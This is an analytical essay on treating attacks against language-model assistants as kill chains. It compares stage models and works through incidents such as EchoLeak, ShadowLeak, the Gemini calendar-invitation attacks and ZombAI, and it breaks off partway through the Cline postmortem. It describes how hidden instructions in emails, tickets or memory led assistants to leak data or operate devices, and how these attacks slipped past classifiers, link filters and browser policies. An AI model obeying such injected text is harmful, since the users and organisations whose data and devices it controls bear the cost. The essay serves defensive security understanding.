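# Treating the compromise of an AI model as an attack chain

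## What an attack chain is and what it means for an AI system

An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each success makes a later step possible. Computer security teams have described break-ins to company and government networks this way since about 2010. Researchers now do the same for attacks on applications built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI assistants.

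Suppose an assistant handles its owner's email. A stranger sends a message that looks like routine office business but contains instructions meant for the assistant. Later the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail. The assistant reads the message, follows the instructions, opens private files and sends their contents to an address the stranger controls.

A similar attack has worked in testing. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025 as an attack on ChatGPT. The email was disguised as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and instructed the assistant to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside site. The attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research into that day's email.

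Four things went wrong, and preventing any one of them would have kept the files private. The mail system delivered a hostile message, the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction, whoever set up the assistant let it open private files while it was reading mail from strangers, and nothing stopped the data from leaving. Any of these could reasonably be called the failure, and each points to a different repair: better filtering, better training of the model, narrower permissions, or a check on outgoing data.

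### The parts of a language-model application

The model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A developer builds an application around it and writes system instructions that set out the assistant's job and its limits. Each time the model runs, the application combines the system instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents it has fetched into a single body of text called the context window.

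Tools let the model take actions as well as answer. The model writes a request, for example to search a mailbox or run code. Ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back into the context window. A model that acts through tools is an agent. Many applications also have memory, meaning notes they save in one session and put back into the context window in the next. Safeguards are anything that blocks, limits or detects harmful use. Some are trained into the model as refusals, and others sit outside it, as filters on incoming text or hard limits on what a tool will do.

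So in the email case, the model only produced text requesting a file, and software with the owner's permissions fetched it.

A model receives all its input in a single stream, and developers tag parts of it with their source, such as the system, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking of these sources. System instructions take priority over the user's, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it. An email reaches the model as tool output, so a stranger's instructions in an email are supposed to have no authority.

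The tags do not enforce that ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why by comparing language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. This works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the most likely next token from the text so far. Training it to favour the real instructions, or marking the data as data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

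Telephone networks had this problem before language models did. They once carried control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that fixing this required redesigning the switch to use Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that moved the commands to a separate channel. Current language models have no separate channel for commands.

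Ye and colleagues looked for the missing boundary between sources inside the models by training probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and estimate which source the model assigns to each token. The training text was identical under every tag, so the probes could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then ran the probes on an ordinary conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags, at 83% with no tags, and at 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. The style of the text therefore mattered far more than its tag. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where they measured the most.

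The gardening test is a case study of one fairly small open model, and the second result is a correlation, so this may not be the whole explanation of why injected instructions work. But it fits what David C concludes from the design alone.

Models do resist some commands from untrusted sources. Ye and colleagues also hid plain commands in web pages, and all but one of the models they tested complied at most 2% of the time. The exception, a small open model, complied 26% of the time. A model may resist because it recognises that the text came from a web page, or only because the command resembles an attack from its training. The second kind of resistance fails when the attack is new. The researchers suspect that current defences are mostly of this kind. They cite work in which human testers acting as attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark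 scores.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into the text a model reads. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. In indirect prompt injection the instructions arrive in a document, message or web page, and the user is the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that indirect injection scales without further effort from the attacker, since one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

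A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do something its developers trained or told it to refuse.

People often use "injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, partly because one piece of text can be both. Brodt and colleagues separate them by what the attacker gains. An injection puts instructions in front of the model, while a jailbreak removes a refusal that would otherwise block them. The email case may need no jailbreak, because the assistant opens files and sends messages for its owner every day. But someone who wants a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon can simply type the request, so the only obstacle is the refusal.

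Researchers draw the line between prompt injection and jailbreaking in different places. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only when the user's message imitates a more trusted source, such as the system instructions. Dividing attacks by what the attacker gains is more useful for following an attack step by step, because it lets us ask what the attacker has now and still lacks. Brodt and colleagues complain that most earlier surveys covered only injection and jailbreaking and did not follow the attack further.

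### Lockheed Martin's kill chain

The habit of asking that question comes from network defence. *Cybersecurity in practice* (Muller, 2024) recounts that defenders long thought of attacks as self-spreading code that hit any machine with a vulnerability it could exploit. They therefore fixed vulnerabilities and updated antivirus software to recognise known code. This worked poorly against patient, well-funded groups that picked a target and kept coming back.

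Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, wrote about such groups from inside one of their targets, the American defence company Lockheed Martin. They objected to two assumptions in standard practice: that the response begins after the break-in, and that the break-in came from a fixable flaw. In their view an intrusion is a progression through phases. They borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where a gap at any step interrupts the whole process, and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

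1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs malicious code into something deliverable, often a PDF or Office document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, typically by email, website or USB drive.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually by way of a software flaw.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor, which keeps the attacker inside.
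6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the attacker runs and can now receive orders.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what they came to do, most often copying data out.

The model became famous for the claim that "just one mitigation breaks the chain". The attacker has to complete all seven stages, so the defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them.

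Their own example shows how this was supposed to work. On 3 March 2009, five people received an email about an aerospace conference, with a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. A similar email came the next day. On 23 March a third arrived, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown even to Microsoft, which didn't issue a patch until May. The defenders couldn't have stopped this attack by recognising its exploit. They caught it because the attackers had reused an internet address from the second attempt, and the backdoor and control server from both earlier ones. The example shows that defenders can catch an attack by its other parts when they can't block the exploit, though it is a company's account of its own success and covers only one group of attackers.

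The claim holds only if the attacker has no way around the blocked stage. Much of the later criticism is that attackers often have one. Microsoft observes in its guide to the model that attackers don't always follow every stage, whereas in the model they go through the stages in order.

Other critics focused on what the stages leave out. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, noted that the first six stages all concern getting in, which takes little time, while everything the attacker then does over months inside the network falls into stage seven. Engel also called the model "completely malware-focused", with no place for a dishonest employee or an intruder who logs in remotely without malware. In a 2016 conference talk, *Using an Expanded Cyber Kill Chain Model to Increase Attack Resiliency*, Malone relabelled the original a "perimeter breach kill chain" and added stages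 for what happens inside. Malone estimated that one of these, in which the attacker studies the systems they ultimately want to manipulate, takes a week to three months. Paul Pols's 2017 thesis at Leiden University extended the sequence to eighteen stages.

Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to detect attacks at earlier stages, before the compromise. But Engel thought that a determined attacker will always get in, and advised anyone who must use the attack-chain model to concentrate on stage seven.

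For AI systems, Engel's side of that argument looks stronger. The hostile email contains no malware, and there is no backdoor to find. There is hardly a perimeter either, because the assistant's job is to read text from strangers. The assistant also already holds its owner's permissions, so a hijacked assistant resembles a dishonest employee, the case the 2011 stages handle worst. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) goes further and suggests that any kill chain could be too simple for the range of risks from advanced AI. Instead, it builds on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour with no fixed order. Brodt and colleagues kept the chain but redrew its seven stages for language-model applications, and warned that attackers may skip or merge them.

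### One flaw, or what the flaw unlocks

EchoLeak, a real counterpart to the opening case, was recorded as one weakness but can also be described as a series of bypasses. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant with access to a company's email, files and chats. A single crafted email could make Copilot leak data without the victim clicking on anything. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft gave the weakness one identifier and one severity score, 9.3 out of 10, described it as "AI command injection", and mitigated it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack got past a classifier meant to catch injected instructions, then past a control on links, and sent the data out through a Microsoft service that the application's security policy allowed.

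Microsoft's record treats the injection as a single flaw to be fixed and scored on its own. This is useful because once a flaw has a number, someone is responsible for fixing it by a deadline, and a success rate on a standard set of attacks lets a developer compare this month's model with last month's. But the score doesn't account for the system the model is part of. An injection that is only a nuisance in a chatbot with no tools can cause a data breach in an assistant with access to a mailbox, even if it succeeds equally often in both. David C rates the impact of an injection as the worst harm an attacker could do if given the assistant's tools directly.

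In the chain view, a defender asks what the injection unlocks, and so which later step could be removed. Willison (2025), writing about EchoLeak, named three conditions that make this kind of theft possible: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. OpenAI similarly describes a "source", through which an attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. These are conditions rather than stages, but they also give the defender something to remove other than the injection itself. For instance, an assistant could lose access to private files while it reads a stranger's mail.

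The two views differ mostly on whether prompt injection, the first step, can be prevented. If it had a fix as complete as the parameterised query is for SQL injection, there would be little reason to study the later steps. David C thinks there may never be one. OpenAI, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay with the same title as their paper, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) conclude that defenders should assume the attacker gets in and work on breaking the later steps. They limit the claim to current language models, and the telephone network shows that a redesign can eventually fix a flaw that patches could not.

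Even if their argument is right, defenders can still stop attacks at the first step. OpenAI reports that most known attempts to get ChatGPT to pass on secrets from a conversation fail because the model refuses. When an attacker does persuade the model, a separate check on outgoing data either prompts the user to confirm the transmission or blocks it.

A chain can also run in two directions from the model. In the email case and in EchoLeak, it runs through the model into the surrounding system, and the victim is the application's user or the company that deployed it. The application's permissions determine how much damage the attacker can do. In the other direction, the user is the attacker, who jailbreaks the model and uses its output or its abilities as an agent against third parties.

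Brodt and colleagues say less about this second direction. They treat the extraction of forbidden information from early chatbots as a minor harm, since an attacker could generally find the same information elsewhere. That is reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but less so for an agent that can write and run code, because a jailbreak then lets the attacker use the agent to carry out tasks as well as to get information. Defense is also harder when the target is someone else's network. Restricting the assistant's access to its owner's files does not protect that network, and the later steps may take place on machines that the model's developer neither runs nor sees.

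## The stages of an attack on a language-model application

Brodt and colleagues describe seven stages of attacks that go through the model to reach the system around it, like the email attack on the assistant. They call the hostile input "promptware": text, images or audio that make an application's model use the application's data, permissions and functions for an attacker. The stages are initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. The first version of the paper, published in January 2026, had only five stages. A February revision added the reconnaissance and command-and-control stages, though an attack can succeed without either.

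### Initial access and privilege escalation

Before initial access, the attacker has no influence over the model but can put text where the application may pick it up, such as the owner's email inbox, a public web page or the chat box. Initial access starts when the attacker sends or plants text containing instructions, and ends when the application places that text in the model's context window.

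An indirect injection works only if the application retrieves the text containing it, which an outsider can't force it to do. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, points out that a hostile document has to be relevant enough to the user's task for the application to retrieve it. The EchoLeak email repeated its instructions under many topic headings, so that Copilot was more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about.

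Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting the model to carry out instructions it would otherwise refuse. The attacker needs a jailbreak that still works, and any particular technique becomes less effective as developers update their models and filters. Often, though, the model wouldn't refuse the instructions in the first place, so no jailbreak is needed.

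### Reconnaissance

Hutchins and colleagues make reconnaissance the first stage. The attackers they had in mind searched conference websites and mailing lists for email addresses and working relationships, because they needed a target and a plausible message before they could send anything.

Reconnaissance is the third stage of the promptware chain. The attacker already has instructions in the context window but may not know what the assistant can reach, so the injected instructions get the model to reveal its connected services, data and capabilities. No human attacker has to be present, and the rest of the attack can adapt to what the model reveals. Brodt and colleagues say in their essay on the chain that this stage relies entirely on the model's ability to reason about its own context. If so, reconnaissance should get easier as models improve.

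The order of the stages changes because of where the information is. Someone who breaks into a company network has to explore it machine by machine. An agent generally already has descriptions of its tools in its context window, because it needs them to do its job, so the quickest way for an attacker to learn what the agent can do is to compromise it first and then ask it.

Some reconnaissance has to happen before then, though. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* puts reconnaissance first, as the 2011 model does, and gives an example in which an attacker wants documents from an application that answers questions out of a database. The attacker learns from the documentation that the database holds valuable information behind access controls, and discovers by testing the application that it also collects comments from a developer forum. The attacker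 needs this second discovery to know that a forum post will get their text in front of the model.

So an attacker may need to learn, before entry, where an application gets its text and, after entry, what the application can do. Brodt and colleagues include a stage only for what the attacker learns after entry. The omission matters little when the way in is as obvious as an email address, but it matters more when the way in is a forum that happens to feed a company's database.

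Reconnaissance by the model is optional because the attacker may already know enough. Anyone who targets a mass-market assistant can presumably open an account and see what it does. Neither of the two attacks that Brodt and colleagues work through in their appendix includes this stage.

### Two kinds of persistence

Without persistence, the attacker's instructions disappear at the end of the session. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways of making them come back.

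In retrieval-dependent persistence, the instructions are stored where the application searches, such as in a mailbox, calendar or company database, and return to the context window only when a search retrieves them. In one of the appendix cases, a 2025 attack on Google's Gemini-powered assistant, researchers put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. The instructions could return whenever the user asked about upcoming events, but they were not guaranteed to.

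In retrieval-independent persistence, the attacker's instructions are in the assistant's own memory, which the application loads into every new conversation whatever the topic. The other appendix case, ChatGPT ZombAI, worked this way. In October 2024 a researcher showed that a web page could get ChatGPT to save the attacker's instructions as a long-term memory.

Retrieval-dependent persistence often requires no extra step from the attacker, because the email that brought the instructions in stays in the mailbox. NVIDIA describes persistence in its forum example as "automatic" because the post keeps working for as long as it remains in the database. It is hard to call that a separate stage, since the attacker completed it by getting the instructions in. Writing to the assistant's memory is a further step that can fail, because the model has to request the change and the application has to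 allow it. A developer could make the user approve every new memory, which might well have stopped ZombAI, but this would not stop the assistant from rereading a hostile email.

### Command and control

Command and control lets an attacker send new instructions after the initial compromise. With persistence alone, they are limited to the instructions they wrote at the start. According to Brodt and colleagues, command and control requires persistence and an application that fetches outside content while it runs. ZombAI had both. The planted memory told ChatGPT to visit a page on the code-hosting site GitHub and follow the instructions there, which the attacker could update by changing what was posted.

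Persistence can be short-lived. In Reprompt, an attack on Microsoft Copilot published in January 2026, Copilot repeatedly fetched new instructions from the attacker's server, but only within one session. Brodt and colleagues count this as "session-scoped" persistence. If persistence requires the instructions to outlive the session, Reprompt had command and control without persistence. Command and control therefore requires only that the instruction to keep checking the server stays in the context window long enough to be useful.

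According to their essay, an attack doesn't strictly need this stage. An attacker with fixed aims can write all the instructions in advance, and one who can email the assistant can send new instructions in a second email. If an agent can run code, an attacker can also stop relying on the model by using an injection to get the agent to install ordinary malware, which then contacts the attacker's server in the usual way. The attack then follows the last three stages of the 2011 kill chain, and a defender can look for it with tools that security teams have used for years.

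### Lateral movement

In lateral movement, the attacker's instructions spread from one compromised application to affect other applications, users or devices. Brodt and colleagues describe several routes, each relying on a connection that somebody set up for convenience.

Some injected instructions can spread from one assistant to another. In the Morris II research, an email containing such instructions caused an assistant to repeat them in the messages it drafted, and the recipients' assistants could then pick them up. The instructions spread this way only if the victim's assistant writes messages, the victim sends them, and the recipients have assistants that read their mail.

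Other attacks exploit the assistant's broad permissions. Google's assistant could control other applications on the phone, so instructions that arrived through the calendar could open Zoom, operate smart-home devices or steal emails through the browser. If the assistant had only been able to read the calendar, the attack could not have spread beyond it.

Text can also travel along an existing flow of data. In AgentFlayer, an attack on the AI code editor Cursor, the attacker needs only a public support form to file a customer support ticket, which the company's software automatically copies into the system its developers use to track work. When a developer asks Cursor to summarise the open tickets, it reads the attacker's ticket too. If the developer has let Cursor run tools without asking, it then searches the code and local files for credentials and sends them out.

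### Actions on objective

In the last stage, the attacker uses control of the application to get what they wanted, most often data. Brodt and colleagues say that the application's capabilities limit the harm, and they name three relevant properties. Tool access determines what kinds of action are possible. Permission scope determines how much damage each action can do. For example, an agent that can sign transactions can lose someone's money, unlike one that only provides financial information. The level of automation affects how likely the damage is, because a person who has to confirm each payment may notice a strange one.

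In late 2023 someone got a car dealership's ChatGPT-powered chatbot to agree to sell a vehicle for one dollar. The prompt injection worked, but nobody lost anything, presumably because the chatbot couldn't complete a sale.

An attack can do more than the first application's permissions allow. In AgentFlayer, the attacker's text entered through a support system that held no source code, and the theft used Cursor's permissions. If an agent can run code, the attacker can also do whatever that code can do on the machine, which may be far more than the developer intended when choosing the agent's tools. To find the worst case, a defender therefore has to examine every application the text could reach.

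### Whether jailbreaking is privilege escalation

In ordinary computing, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the system had denied. Brodt and colleagues accept that a language model has no user accounts or administrator, but they argue that safety training still acts as a boundary. Developers train a model to refuse some things it is able to do, and the system instructions add limits for the application. A jailbreak takes the attacker across that boundary. The essay compares this to moving from a standard user account to an administrator's.

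This description is reasonable when a refusal is the only obstacle. Someone who asks a chatbot how to make a weapon still has the same account after the jailbreak, but can now get output that was unavailable before.

The comparison with an administrator does not hold for an agent with tools. An operating system lets administrators do things that it blocks for everyone else. A jailbreak changes which tool requests the model will write, but the software that carries them out applies the same rules as before. If the developer has removed the tool that opens private files, a jailbroken model still cannot use it.

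The email attack may not need a jailbreak. David C treats this kind of attack as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a component with high privileges makes a request on behalf of someone with lower ones. On this account, the escalation happens when the assistant acts on the stranger's text, whether or not the attacker used a jailbreak.

Brodt and colleagues concede that some attacks don't need a jailbreak. If the injected instructions ask for something the model would do under normal conditions, they write, "initial access alone may suffice". Their table of cases has no entry under privilege escalation, the jailbreaking stage, for HashJack, an attack on AI browsers that still led to phishing and data theft. But they also call a successful jailbreak "the key to enabling the next steps", which can't be true of attacks that work without one.

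McHugh keeps the term but divides it into two categories. Alignment bypass overcomes a model's refusal. Capability abuse steers an agent into using permissions it already has, which can work without overcoming a refusal. McHugh classifies EchoLeak mainly as capability abuse.

The two papers disagree about the privilege escalation in SpAIware, an attack that wrote instructions into ChatGPT's memory and then continuously sent out the user's data. The January version of Brodt and colleagues' paper lists it as an "instruction override", while McHugh lists it as capability abuse. McHugh has a separate component, the "context-break", for text that makes a model act as if its trusted instructions have ended and new ones have begun. In McHugh's scheme, telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions changes whose orders it follows but doesn't by itself get it to do something it would otherwise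 refuse.

McHugh's distinction is more useful because the two kinds call for different fixes. Better refusal training helps against alignment bypass but much less against capability abuse, for which narrower permissions are the more obvious remedy. The email attack would get past even a model that resists every jailbreak, which a defender who took the second stage literally might not expect.

The original label, privilege escalation, fits one technique rather well. Some agents fix their plan before they read untrusted text and can't add new actions afterwards. Attackers have got around this by writing instructions that take effect only when the user later sends an innocuous message, such as a thank-you, as in the attack on Google's assistant. The delay gives the attacker access to actions that the application's design had withheld, which is close to what privilege escalation ordinarily means.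 Brodt and colleagues list the technique under privilege escalation in their table of cases but discuss it in the text under initial access, as a form of evasion, which suggests that they also found the boundary hard to draw.

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in its catalogue of attacks on AI, classes a jailbreak as privilege escalation only when the attacker wants the model to invoke tools or perform actions. When the attacker wants forbidden information or content, it classes the jailbreak as defense evasion. This separates chatbots from agents, but it still covers only cases where the attacker had to get past a safeguard.

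### Other stage models

Other researchers divide the same kind of attack into different stages. NVIDIA uses five stages and a loop, in which an attacker who has taken control of an agent repeats earlier steps to extend that control. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, uses six stages, the last of which is carried out by the defender. The table matches the stages by what happens in them, but only approximately, because some stages cover more than one event.

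| What happens | Brodt and colleagues | NVIDIA | Truong-Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the application from outside | no stage | recon | no stage |
| The attacker puts text where the application will find it | initial access | poison | insertion |
| The application gives the text to the model | initial access | hijack | exposure and selection |
| The model treats the text as an instruction | no stage | hijack | interpretation and planning |
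| The model drops a refusal | privilege escalation | no stage | no stage |
| The model surveys its own tools and data | reconnaissance | no stage | no stage |
| The instructions outlast the session | persistence | persist | persistence and propagation |
| The attacker sends new instructions | command and control | iterate/pivot | no stage |
| The attack spreads | lateral movement | iterate/pivot | persistence and propagation |
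| The harm occurs | actions on objective | impact | activation and action |
| Defenders respond | no stage | no stage | detection, containment and recovery |

The fourth row shows a gap in the promptware chain. Initial access ends once the attacker's text is in the context window, and the next stage deals with refusals. No stage covers whether the model treats that text as an instruction, which it often doesn't. In Ye and colleagues' tests with commands hidden in web pages, the text usually reached the model and nothing further happened. Under Brodt and colleagues' stages, these results would count as successful initial access, with no obvious stage for recording the failure.

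This may also explain why they list instruction overrides under privilege escalation, the closest stage available. NVIDIA's hijack stage avoids the problem because it covers the point where the attacker "gains functional control" of the model. That is probably the more important event to record when measuring where attacks fail.

Other researchers classify the injection itself rather than the course of the attack. McHugh uses seven components to do this. PIAtlas, a taxonomy of prompt injections from *SoK* (2026), excludes lifecycle stages such as persistence.

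### Whether the stages collapse

A more basic objection is that attacks on agents don't have distinct stages. Pillar Security, a company that tests AI systems, argues in *The AI Kill Chain* that an attacker can pack reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery into one piece of content, and that exploitation happens as soon as the model reads it. Command and control and lateral movement then happen as the agent makes one tool call after another. Pillar Security says the sequence shrinks to four steps, although it lists only three: initial access, execution, and a cascade of tool calls.

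In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to read a report of a software problem that contains injected instructions. The agent opens a local file of secrets without asking for approval, encodes the contents and sends them to an address the attacker controls. Once the attacker has posted the report, the developer's one ordinary request is enough to trigger all of these steps.

Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip or merge stages, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". McHugh also reads the chain as a set of optional stages that need not run in order.

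That is a fair answer, but it makes the model hard to test. If stages can be missing, merged or out of order, no attack can count as evidence against the model, and it can be judged only by whether it helps people find places to intervene. The answer also gives up part of the 2011 model's appeal. Hutchins and colleagues had weeks between the first email and the third to study the attackers' infrastructure, whereas an agent can go from reading an instruction to sending out a file before any analyst has seen an alert.

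Even a fast attack has parts that software can block separately. The attack in Pillar Security's example uses three tool calls, which read the report, open the file of secrets and contact the outside address. The software that carries out these calls could block the opening of the file or any contact with an unknown address, and blocking a call would take no longer than carrying it out.

In NVIDIA's forum example, the stages come closer to merging into a single step. The application retrieves the hostile post along with internal documents and gives both to the model, which writes an answer with the private data encoded in a link. The user's browser loads the link automatically, sending the data to the attacker's server. A single model call covers everything from reading the instructions to preparing the theft. A check between tool calls would have nothing to inspect, but controls are still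 possible before and after the model call. The application could process forum posts and internal documents in separate calls, or the browser could refuse to contact unfamiliar servers.

Other attacks are spread out over time. Truong-Le and colleagues emphasise that insertion and activation may happen far apart and in different components. An attacker can plant text in a document, a tool description or an agent's memory long before any agent acts on it. The ticket in AgentFlayer does nothing until a developer asks for a summary, which could be days after the attacker filed it. Until then, it sits in two company systems, where someone could find and delete it.

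## Public incidents read stage by stage

Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of their seven stages each one included, to show that attacks on real products pass through several stages.

| Period | Cases | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
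| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

None of the 3 attacks from 2023 had four or more stages, compared with 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025–2026. No attack had more than five. The table and a case-by-case count both give 22 attacks with at least four stages, but the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one" and its introduction says "at least fifteen", which is the figure for 2025–2026 alone.

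Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have steadily covered more of the chain. But most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, and only three cases are from 2023. The share of attacks with four or more stages then rose from 58% to 71%, and reclassifying three of the later cases would erase that difference. The share with five stages barely rose, from 3 of 12 to 6 of 21. The earliest five-stage attack, the email worm Morris II, dates from March 2024.

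The cases are also a poor sample of attacks in general. Brodt and colleagues picked prominent ones, and most are demonstrations by researchers, who get attention for showing something new. One security researcher, Johann Rehberger, is the source for 12 of the 36. Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the survey, also co-wrote the studies behind three of the nine five-stage attacks, including the only attack of the 36 with a reconnaissance stage. Someone who sets out to show that hostile instructions can spread or survive will build an attack in which they do, but a criminal who can get the data in three stages has no reason to add two more.

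Over the same period, AI products gained features that attackers could use. An attacker can't plant instructions in the long-term memory of a chatbot that has none, or open other applications through an assistant that can only produce text. Coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to credentials, account for 7 of the 21 recent cases and none of the earlier ones. The longer chains may therefore reflect what developers built more than how skilled attackers became, which still matters to anyone deciding whether to give an assistant a memory.

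The count also depends on what qualifies as a stage. Excluding retrieval-dependent persistence, which often requires no extra step from the attacker, drops five attacks below four stages. That leaves 17 with four or more, 5 of 12 in 2024 and 12 of 21 afterwards. The share still rises after 2024, but from a lower level.

A longer chain does not mean a worse attack. In a 2025 demonstration, an injection got the coding agent Devin to run code that installed ordinary remote-control malware, which gave the attacker lasting control of the machine. But the case has only three stages in the survey, because everything after the injection happened outside the model.

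### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The survey divides EchoLeak into four stages: an email arrives, privileges escalate, the email persists in the mailbox, and data leaves. It counts Copilot's automatic mixing of the email with internal documents as privilege escalation, though Microsoft designed Copilot to do this and no jailbreak was involved. Nearly everything difficult about the attack happens in the final stage.

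Reddy and Gujral instead divide the attack by the safeguards it had to get past. Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, wrote the email as an ordinary request to its human recipient, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email alongside internal files, which put the attacker's instructions and the company's secrets in the same context window. But Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attacker still needed a way to get the data out.

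The data could leave through a link in Copilot's answer, with the stolen data written into the address. Microsoft's filter removed outside links but missed one way of writing them, so an employee who clicked the link would send the data out. An image in place of the link needed no click, because the chat window loads images automatically, but the browser's security policy blocked sites that were not on an approved list. Aim Labs found a Microsoft Teams service on that list that would fetch outside addresses on request, and the data went out through it.

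The link filter mattered more than the browser policy. If the browser policy had held, the attacker could still have used the version that needed one click. A filter that recognised every link format would have stopped both versions, since the image relied on the same gap in the filter.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published its advisory on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Doing so makes Copilot somewhat less useful, but it would still work against an email that fooled the classifier.

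Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. That claim seems to conflict with the survey, which lists similar thefts demonstrated against Bing Chat in June 2023 and Slack's AI in August 2024. Ratings of EchoLeak's severity also differ. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, but the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

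The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from the service's own computers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the problem in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users. ShadowLeak is more worrying for a company that relies on inspecting outgoing traffic, because the data never leaves through the company's network.

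### The calendar invitation

EchoLeak took ingenuity because Copilot had few ways to act. Google's assistant had many more. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrated 14 attacks on the web, mobile and Google Assistant versions of Gemini, using text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. Some produced spam or deleted calendar events. Others opened the windows in a connected home, switched on its boiler, or streamed video of the user.

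In the video attack, the attacker put instructions in the invitation's title that described opening links as part of the assistant's job. When the user later typed something like "thank you", the assistant opened a link that started a Zoom call on the phone. The attacker needed only the user's email address to send the invitation. By the survey's count, the attack included five stages, all except reconnaissance and command-and-control.

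Nassi and colleagues rated the threats with a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the highest of its four ratings for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, which cover the equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time the attacker needs, how often an opportunity arises, and how much the victim has to do. A grid combines impact and likelihood into a level of risk. They rated 73% of the threats as high to critical risk.

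The likelihood score measures how easy an attack would be, not how often anyone tries one. An attack that needs only a laptop and an email address scores high even if no criminal ever attempts it. The researchers also attacked only their own accounts, so the 73% is best read as a measure of how exposed the assistant was in early 2025.

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on its live products. Google said it had deployed better classifiers for injected instructions, stricter handling of web addresses and more requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions. The confirmations address the delayed trigger most directly, because a user's "thank you" should no longer be enough to start a video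 call. The researchers estimated that fixes could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

### The Cline release

EchoLeak and the calendar attack had no known victims, but in February 2026 an intruder reached real users through Cline, an AI coding agent that developers install on their own computers.

Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the problem to December 2025, when the company set up a separate agent, based on Claude, to sort the problem reports on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could post a report, and the agent could run commands while handling it. An attacker could therefore get the agent to run code by putting instructions in a report's title.

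The agent could read Cline's source code and write to the problem reports, but it couldn't change the code or publish anything. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated job that built Cline's nightly release. Someone who could run code through the agent could leave altered files in that store, and the release job would run them. That job held the credentials for publishing new versions. A reviewer who checked only the agent's own permissions would have missed this route.

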